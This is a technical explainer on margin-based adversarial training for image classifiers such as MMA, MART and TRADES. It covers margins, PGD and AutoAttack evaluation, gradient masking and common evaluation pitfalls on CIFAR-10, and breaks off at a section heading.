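# Margin-Based and Boundary-Aware Adversarial Training for Image Classifiers

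## Adversarial training and what a margin is

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Even a very accurate network can be easy to fool, because a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Adversarial training, the most common defence, generates deliberately altered images during training and fits the network to them, so that the label stays the same in a small neighbourhood around each picture. Margin-based and boundary-aware methods are versions of adversarial training whose loss function (the quantity that training reduces) depends on how close each image is to the boundary where the predicted label changes. The best known are Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA) and Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART).

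### From pixels to a loss

Most experiments with these methods use CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number is an integer from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 before passing it to the network.

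For an image x the network computes one score per class, z_1 to z_K, with K = 10 on CIFAR-10. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then needs a single number that is small when the network does well. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a true class y is

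CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose an image classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the cross-entropy is about 0.41. The cross-entropy approaches zero only as the probability of the true class approaches one.

### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 limit

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Given an image x that the network correctly classifies as y, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as any x′ that has valid pixel values, lies within a distance ε of x and receives a label other than y.

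The distance is usually the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. All 3,072 values in an image may change at once, each by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the standard budget, and papers from 2026 still use it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why changing each pixel by three per cent of its range can be enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. Adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n pixel values with an average absolute weight of m. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m.

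Random noise does much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. Training on it also works poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random noise on the MNIST handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial images. Training on adversarial examples instead cut a comparable network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Two figures describe the result of such training. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under attack, and images it gets wrong without an attack also count as failures. For an ordinarily trained network, robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* reports a fall from about 96% to almost zero.

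### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as one optimisation problem inside another. With θ for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation, it is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Standard adversarial training (AT) solves this problem with cross-entropy as the loss and the same ε for every image.

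Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss here. It repeats one step:

x^(t+1) = Π[ x^(t) + α · sign(∇ CE(x^(t), y)) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the permitted range.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and α = 2, with these and all pixel values measured in units of 1/255. For example, if a pixel value is originally 100, the attack can change it to anything from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 103. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value while the weights stay fixed. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, a higher value means a higher loss, so the attack raises the value by 2, to 105. If the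 gradient is negative, the attack lowers the value to 101.

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one. This suits the L∞ limit, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels regardless of the others. Two more upward steps take the pixel to 107 and then 109. Because 109 is outside the limit, the projection sets it back to 108. Implementations also clip values to the range from 0 to 255.

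*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly writes the gradient in this step with respect to the weights, so anyone copying the step from a paper should check the gradient.

After the last step, training treats the perturbed image as a constant and updates the weights by an ordinary gradient step on its loss. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the min-max objective if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the runs ended in many different places with very similar losses, which they took as a sign that PGD comes close to the worst case. Croce and Hein later found that PGD with a fixed step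 size and cross-entropy can significantly overestimate robustness.

PGD-n means PGD with n steps. Papers commonly use PGD-10 to make training examples and PGD-20 for a quick test. The ten training steps account for most of the method's computation, since each needs a forward and a backward pass before the one pass that updates the weights. The attack also depends on the step size, which varies between papers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses 2/255 in both training and testing, while *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses ε/10, which is 0.8/255.

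Robust accuracy therefore means little without the attack and the ε used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient-sign step, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Changing ε has an even larger effect. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a large set of PGD attacks to test a network trained with standard AT at 8/255. The network's robust accuracy was 67.7% at 4/255, 46.5% at 8/255 and 12.3% at 16/255.

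Those are old models. *Auto-ART* (2026) takes ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, whose robust accuracies at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 70.69%. Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 points where the match is direct. The robust models in its sample have accuracies between 27% and 64% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

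### The decision boundary and three margins

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit, and the network's label changes across it. The min-max problem requires that a box around each training image, extending ε in every direction, lie entirely on the correct side of the boundary. Separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could fail to learn such a boundary and instead predict the same class for every input.

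How much room an image has before it meets the boundary is its margin, and the literature uses the word for at least three quantities. The input margin is the distance itself, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the label of x + δ differs from the label of x

Ding and colleagues set the input margin to zero for an image the network already misclassifies, because no perturbation is needed to cause an error.

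An image is robust at ε if the network classifies it correctly and its input margin is larger than ε, so robust accuracy under a perfect attack would be the share of such images. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) checked this with estimated margins in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. The share of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with a margin above 8/255 differed from the AutoAttack result by 1.3 points on average. Margins have to be estimated because computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable. The size of the perturbation found by any successful attack is an upper bound on the true margin.

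The logit margin, by contrast, takes one forward pass:

logit margin = z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j

The margin is positive for a correct prediction, negative for a wrong one and zero on the boundary. Its definition varies slightly between papers. Ding and colleagues reverse the sign of the expression and use it as a loss, and Ngnawé and colleagues replace the true class with the predicted one.

The probability margin is the same difference after softmax:

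probability margin = p_y − max_{j≠y} p_j

The probability margin is the true class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, so it lies between −1 and 1. If the true class has probability 0.6 and the only other class has 0.4, the margin is 0.2. If the probabilities are reversed, it is −0.2. Wang and colleagues use this margin to set the weight of each training image.

### A linear example

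With two classes and a linear model, all three margins are easy to compute. Let the input have just two values, and let the difference between the true class's logit and the other be

g(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, −1) and g(x) = 0.4

The logit margin is 0.4. A perturbation reaches the boundary when it reduces g to zero. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the most effective perturbation lowers the first value by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces g by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The input margin is therefore 0.4/4 = 0.1. Under L2 (straight-line) distance, the divisor is the length of w, √10, and the margin is about 0.126.

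For a linear model, the margin is the logit difference divided by the dual norm of its gradient, which is the L1 norm for an L∞ limit and the L2 norm for an L2 limit. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) applies the same formula to deep networks as an approximation.

Now multiply all the logits by 10. Every decision stays as it was, and so does the boundary.

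| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.4 | 4 |
| Probability margin | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Input margin, L∞ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input margin, L2 | 0.126 | 0.126 |

The network looks far more confident and its loss is almost zero, yet the same perturbation still fools it. Robustness depends on the logit margin relative to how fast the logits change with the input, so a loss that rewards only a larger logit margin can fall without making the network more robust.

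Computing the loss on adversarial examples partly closes this loophole. At ε = 0.15, the worst perturbation lowers g from 0.4 to −0.2, so the classifier is wrong, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises the cross-entropy from 0.80 to 2.13. At ε = 0.05, the classifier is still correct in the worst case, with g = 0.2, and scaling up the logits still lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

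In deep networks the relation is looser still, because the layers stretch distances unevenly. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) notes that methods which enlarge margins in a network's internal representation do not necessarily maximise input margins. But within a single trained model, the logit margin is often a decent guide to which images are fragile. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked test images by logit margin and by estimated input margin, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Most of their 19 CIFAR-10 models scored between 0.7 and 0.82. The three lowest were an MMA model at 0.28, another model from a margin-maximising method at 0.43, and a MART model at 0.68. Three models are too few to show that margin-based training causes the mismatch, but they are a good reason not to judge such a network's robustness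 by its logits.

### Two facts about training images

Standard AT uses the same loss and the same ε for every image, even though some images lie much closer to the boundary than others. Ding and colleagues tracked 500 random CIFAR-10 training images through standard AT with an L2 limit of 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of them had an input margin below 0.05, practically on the boundary, while others had margins above 2.5. The fixed limit was therefore about fifty times too large for the first group, and the network was already robust to perturbations of that size on the second.

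Some training images are on the wrong side of the decision boundary before any attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer network with standard AT and found that it misclassified 13% of the unperturbed training images, or about 6,500. Strictly speaking, an adversarial example of such an image is undefined, since there is no correct decision to overturn. Standard AT still perturbs the image and trains the network to assign the correct label to the result.

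MMA responds by giving each correctly classified image its own ε. Much of the rest of the family keeps ε fixed and makes one or both of two additions to the loss. The first is a margin term, which grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. Cross-entropy ignores how the wrong classes share their probability: if the true class has 0.5, the loss is the same whether a single rival holds the other half, which puts the image on the boundary, or nine rivals hold about 0.06 each. A margin term separates the two cases. The second is a KL consistency term, with a weight λ:

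λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = λ · Σ_k p_k(x) · log( p_k(x) / p_k(x′) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the network gives the image x and its perturbed version x′ the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. TRADES adds this term to the cross-entropy on clean images, and MART combines it with a margin term. The KL divergence does not use the true label, so it still makes sense for an image that the network misclassifies.

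## Measuring robustness with PGD and stronger attacks

An attack that fools a network on an image proves that the network is not robust there, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. How loose the bound is depends on both the attack and the training loss, so a loss that gives higher measured accuracy than another under a weak attack can give lower accuracy under a strong one.

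Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, give an example from fast adversarial training, a family of methods that need less compute and mostly make their training examples in a single gradient step. They trained every method on the same ResNet-18 with the same settings. Under PGD-10, a fast method called LIET had a robust accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 55.1% for standard AT with weight averaging. Under AutoAttack the order reversed, with LIET at 50.0% and standard AT at 50.5%. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a similar reversal, with MART ahead of TRADES under PGD and behind it under AutoAttack.

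It therefore helps to choose ε, the attack for selecting the checkpoint and the attack for the final figure before training. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. They ran AutoAttack only on the finished model because it is too slow to run after every epoch. For an image that withstands every attack in AutoAttack, the full test takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries to the network, compared with 20 steps for PGD-20. However, selecting by PGD accuracy may favor a checkpoint on which PGD happens to work badly, which is one more reason not to report the PGD figure alone.

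### The choices in a PGD test

Papers always state the number of PGD steps, but beyond a few dozen it matters little. *MemLoss* (2025) attacked a TRADES-type model with PGD and measured an accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps, 52.10% after 500 and 52.10% after 1,000. Croce and Hein saw the same plateau and concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A plateau means that PGD has got as far as it can with its loss and step size, but adversarial examples may still exist elsewhere in the permitted range.

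The step size has to be large enough for the attack to cross the range of allowed perturbations. Ten steps of ε/10 take a pixel from its original value to the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. Croce and Hein compared steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. Momentum with a step of ε/4 (2/255 at the usual limit) gave the lowest robust accuracy most often, but the best setting varied from model to model. The 2ε step worked best mainly on models with misleading gradients, where it amounts to a random search.

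Restarts run the attack again from new random points, and an image counts as broken if any run breaks it. On the *MemLoss* model, ten restarts of PGD-40 lowered robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point, to 51.86%. The result can also depend on which perturbation the code returns. Many libraries return the last one, so they can miss an adversarial example that the attack found earlier. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, which records the best perturbation found within the budget.

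The choice of loss matters most. Averaged over the 43 models, robust accuracy under PGD with momentum was 54.8% when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 50.4% when it maximised the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. Changing the step size had a much smaller effect on average, and a better step-size scheme, described below, lowered the cross-entropy figure by less than one percentage point.

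### Why cross-entropy can mislead an attack

For cross-entropy, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇CE(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

The first term lowers the true class's logit and the second raises the others. When p_y is close to one, 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

An L∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so this affects it only because computers round. With a logit margin of 110, the probability of each wrong class is below 10⁻⁴⁷, which is smaller than any positive number in single precision. Both terms are therefore rounded to zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, the attack leaves the pixel unchanged. PGD then fails even though the network is no harder to fool. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for attacks and make the model look more robust than it is.

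Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. With smaller logits, the same attack found far more adversarial examples. The model's clean accuracy was 81.3%. On the full test set, its accuracy was 79.7% under a strong cross-entropy attack and 40.2% under AutoAttack.

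Very small logits can also make a model appear more robust than it is. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 models and found two whose logits were so close to zero that no class ever received a probability above 0.51. With logits this small, the loss barely changes from one attack step to the next. One of these models, by Jin and Rinard, had 52.3% robust accuracy under a cross-entropy attack. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range before the softmax lowered this to 18.3%, and further changes to the loss lowered it to 7.5%.

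The CW loss avoids the softmax, so it does not saturate in this way. But it still scales with the logits, and Croce and Hein found it up to 21 points worse than the scale-free loss they designed to replace it.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the user has nothing to tune. Its first part is Auto-PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy, with 100 steps and no restarts. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, eight times the usual 2/255 when ε is 8/255, and checks its progress at shrinking intervals, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. This schedule lets APGD explore the permitted range with large steps before refining the result with smaller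 ones.

The second part runs APGD on the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. In its basic form the loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_π1 is the largest logit and z_π3 the third largest. The numerator is the logit margin. Adding a constant to all logits changes neither difference, and multiplying them by a positive constant changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Take the logits 2, 1 and 0 with the first class true. The DLR loss is −1/2. With logits of 20, 10 and 0 it is −10/20, which is again −1/2, while the cross-entropy falls from 0.41 to less than 0.0001. A network cannot weaken this attack just by inflating its logits.

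AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because the old one would fix the loss at −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. APGD runs for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. An untargeted attack tends to move toward the wrong class that looks closest at the start, but another may be easier to reach. The targeted form gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

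The third part, targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class by a plane, moves towards it, and tries to shrink the perturbation. The attack succeeds on an image if the final perturbation is within ε. FAB uses gradients of the logits, without applying softmax, and also runs against nine target classes.

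Square Attack, the last part of AutoAttack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, reads the network's scores and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, for up to 5,000 queries. This makes it useful against networks whose gradients carry no information. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous. Accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.3% under FAB, which found no adversarial examples, but fell to 32.3% under targeted APGD and 20.4% under Square Attack.

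AutoAttack then counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined robust accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. On one model by Wang and Zhang, 33.6% of images withstood targeted APGD and 31.2% withstood FAB, but only 29.4% withstood all four attacks.

Croce and Hein applied this procedure to 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Robust accuracy fell by 3.0 points for Mądry and colleagues' model, and from 68.7% to 36.5% for a method that trains on images interpolated towards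 other classes.

For networks trained with standard AT, the second part does nearly all the work. *ExGrad* (2026) gives a breakdown for a WideResNet-34-10 (a 34-layer network ten times the standard width) on CIFAR-10:

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 55.2% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 54.5% |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 51.9% |
| AutoAttack | 51.8% |

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) likewise reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed in its experiments with a fast training method. On such models, the two attacks are a precaution against gradient masking.

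### Imbalanced gradients

A network can have large, smooth gradients that still point an attack in the wrong direction. The CW loss is the difference between the largest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit, so its gradient is the sum of a contribution from each. If one contribution is much larger, it determines the attack's direction. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

Their example has one input value x and two classes, with logits z_1 and z_2. The classifier correctly predicts class 1 at x = 0, and the attack may move x anywhere between −2 and 2. Suppose that near x = 0, z_1 falls by three units per unit increase in x and z_2 falls by one. The loss z_2 − z_1 then rises by two units per unit of x, so the attack moves right. It ends at x = 2, where z_1 is still larger than z_2 and the prediction is still correct. At x = −2, however, z_2 exceeds z_1 and the classifier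 is wrong. An attack that maximized z_2 alone would have moved left and succeeded.

For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the margin decomposition attack optimizes only one term of the margin loss, either raising the largest wrong logit or lowering the true one, and alternating between the two across restarts. For the remaining 80 steps, it optimizes the full margin loss. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero along a cosine curve.

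Ma and colleagues tested the margin decomposition attack on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On six of them, including an MMA model, it lowered robust accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks did. In one of the largest discrepancies with plain PGD, a model trained by adversarial interpolation had a robust accuracy of 73.1% under PGD with five restarts but 45.1% under margin decomposition.

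More computation did not correct PGD's estimate. With 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 images, PGD still measured 70.7% robust accuracy on that model, and an attack with momentum did worse than plain PGD. Four of the affected models also passed the usual tests for gradient masking. Many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, an attack with no effective limit on perturbation size always succeeded, attacks without access to gradients were weaker than PGD, and 100,000 random perturbations per image produced no adversarial examples.

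AutoAttack does much better. It measured 36.5% on the interpolation model, well below the figure from untargeted margin decomposition, because trying all nine targets gives it other ways around the dominant term. When Ma and colleagues put two versions of their attack into an ensemble of four, the result was at most 0.4 points lower than AutoAttack's on any of the 17 models, so margin decomposition adds little to AutoAttack. It is most useful for checking a PGD figure, which it can do with fairly little compute.

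One cause of the imbalance is easy to introduce by accident. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a softer one and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes. This flattens the differences between the wrong logits and shrinks their gradients, so the true logit dominates. Ma and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks with and without smoothing, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5:

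| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Standard AT | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Standard AT, with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing raised the accuracy of standard AT under PGD by almost six points but did not raise it under the stronger attack. A gain that large would be a good result for a new loss, so a PGD comparison in which only one side uses label smoothing can't show which method is more robust. Pan and Yao apply smoothing of 0.4 to every method, which is fair to all of them but may widen the gap between their PGD and AutoAttack results.

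### Warning signs

Several checks that need little compute can reveal that robust accuracy has been overestimated. The ranges below are rough guides for CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, based on the experiments above and those described after the table.

| Check | Usual result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy | 3 to 5 points | More than about 7 points |
| Untargeted minus targeted APGD on DLR | 1 to 3 points | More than about 6 points |
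| Cross-entropy attack after rescaling the logits | Little change | A sharp fall in robust accuracy |
| More steps and restarts | A few tenths of a point | Accuracy keeps falling |
| Square Attack compared with APGD | Square Attack is weaker | Square Attack is stronger |
| Attack with ε = 255/255 | 0% accuracy | Some images survive |

The first check would have caught all four models that Schwinn and colleagues singled out for their unusual logits or gradients. Each had a gap of more than seven points between PGD and stronger attacks, while the other 15 models had smaller gaps. The second check would have caught six models in Croce and Hein's study, which lost 6.7 to 12.5 points when the DLR attack became targeted. The published figures for five of them were 23 to 40 points too high, and the figure for the sixth, an MMA model, was 5.7 points too high. A gap is a reason to look further, but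 it does not prove that a published figure is wrong. A model by Alayrac and colleagues lost 5.8 points in the same comparison, but its published figure of 56.3% almost exactly matched the AutoAttack result.

The last check is to run an attack that is allowed to turn any image into any other, which should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, found a ResNet-20 that kept 16% accuracy under such an attack because of a problem with the attack's cross-entropy gradients. Passing this check rules out few problems, as the models with imbalanced gradients show.

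These checks need repeating when the training settings change, even if the loss stays the same. *Auto-ART* cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, normally a sound method, showed gradient masking at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and λ. Random seeds can also matter. In Pan and Yao's tests, a fast method called ELLE averaged 47.2% under PGD-50 and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two sound runs and one that collapsed, so it helps to examine each run separately.

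### Evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind the RobustBench leaderboard. For each model, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy found so far, and the second figure is worth checking. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built attack ensembles automatically and ran them on 45 leading defences from the leaderboard. For 29 of these defences, they found a lower robust accuracy than any previously known.

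A model's place on the leaderboard is only weak evidence about the loss it was trained with. Pan and Yao point out that entries differ in architecture and training schedule, and the leading ones increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. Some figures labelled AutoAttack are also not comparable with the leaderboard's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. With 2,500 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error alone is about one percentage point, as large as many of the differences between losses.

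Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single ε. They use attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as ε varied, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L∞. The choice of test ε matters for MMA because training with a different ε for each image can make it look better at some test values and worse at others.

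Their results also indicate how much AutoAttack misses on ordinary models. They scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best result any attack in their pool found on each image, with 100% for a perfect match. Under L∞, AutoAttack scored above 98% on all 13 held-out models. Their own ensemble did at least as well on ten of these, but there was little room to improve. Nobody knows how far the pool's best results are from the true worst case.

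AutoAttack can badly overestimate robustness when a defence changes which outputs count as correct. For CIFAR-10, some recent defences add a "dummy" class for each of the ten real classes, giving the network 20 outputs. Training steers adversarial examples of cats towards the dummy cat class, and at test time the system reports a dummy cat as a cat. An attack that only lowers the cat logit tends to push the image into the dummy cat class, which the system still reports as a cat.

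Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attack both outputs at once in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. Their loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy for the true class and for its dummy, with more weight on whichever has the larger logit. They also divide the logits by the gap between the top two to deal with the scaling problem. For standard AT combined with dummy classes, AutoAttack measured 58.6% robust accuracy, which would have looked excellent for a ResNet-18. DAWA lowered it to 32.0% in 100 steps and to 29.5% with 1,000 steps and multiple targets. The same defence built on MART fell from 50.2% to 39.8%.

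The remedy is an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues asked for adaptive attacks in their 2019 evaluation checklist, along with a diverse set of attacks and proof that the attacks had converged. AutoAttack on the full test set is a reasonable final test for a margin-based loss that leaves the network with one output per class and the usual decision rule. If a method changes the outputs or how they are turned into a prediction, the attack has to target the changed rule.

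## Adding a KL consistency term: TRADES and its variants

Standard AT trains only on perturbed images and uses a single loss term for both accuracy and robustness. TRADES uses two terms. One rewards a correct prediction on the clean image, the other penalises any change in that prediction under attack, and a weight λ sets the balance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced the loss in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and their entry based on it came first among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 robustness competition. TRADES is still a common baseline, and MART builds on it.

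### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an image under attack for two reasons. Either it misclassifies the image without any perturbation, which Zhang and colleagues call natural error, or it classifies the image correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, which they call boundary error. No image falls into both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

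The boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. A WideResNet-34-10 trained using TRADES with λ = 6 had a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20 at ε = 0.031. Its natural error was therefore 15.1%, and its boundary error was at least 28.3%, since PGD may have missed some adversarial examples.

A toy example shows how natural and robust error can conflict. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes on successive intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong on half of them, but no perturbation changes its output, so its robust error is also 50%. CIFAR-10 images of different classes usually lie more than 2ε apart, so the example does not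 prove that the trade-off is unavoidable for real images.

### From the split to a loss

Both errors are counts of images, and a count does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Zhang and colleagues replace each count with a smooth upper bound. With two classes, the network needs only one score f(x), whose sign gives the label. If an image lies within ε of the boundary, some permitted x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, and the product f(x)·f(x′) is then zero or negative. Take a function φ that is at least 1 for such products and falls towards zero for large positive ones. It follows that

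boundary error ≤ average over x of [ max over x′ of φ(λ · f(x) · f(x′)) ]

Replacing f(x′) with the true label gives a similar bound on the natural error. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. When they trained a network to tell ones from threes in MNIST, the two sides of the combined bound differed by less than 0.007.

The proof covers two classes only. For ten classes, Zhang and colleagues substitute cross-entropy for φ as a heuristic and move the weight outside the function. In its usual form the loss is

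TRADES(x, y) = CE(x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, and many later papers call it β. Their second term is a cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed predictions, while later descriptions, such as the one in *SORA* (2026), use the KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction. The perturbation does not affect that entropy, so both versions give the same attack, but in the weight update the extra entropy would also reward confident clean predictions.

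### One training step

With the settings Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the prediction p(x) on the clean image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level, to get the starting point x′.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), and project x′ back to within 0.031 of x after each.
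4. Compute the full loss from the predictions on x and x′, and update the weights.

The noise in the second step is essential because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when x′ = x. Its gradient there is also zero, so without the noise PGD would never move away from the clean image.

The attack searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, without using the true label, whereas the attack in standard AT lowers the probability of the true class. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) combines the two objectives by maximising the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence. The attack takes as many steps as in standard AT, and only the final update needs more computation, because it processes both the clean and the perturbed images.

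Two details of PyTorch's KL function can change the loss without raising an error. The function takes the log-probabilities of the perturbed image first and the clean probabilities second, the reverse of the order in the formula. By default, it also averages over both classes and images, which makes the term ten times too small on CIFAR-10. The "batchmean" setting gives the intended value.

### A three-class example

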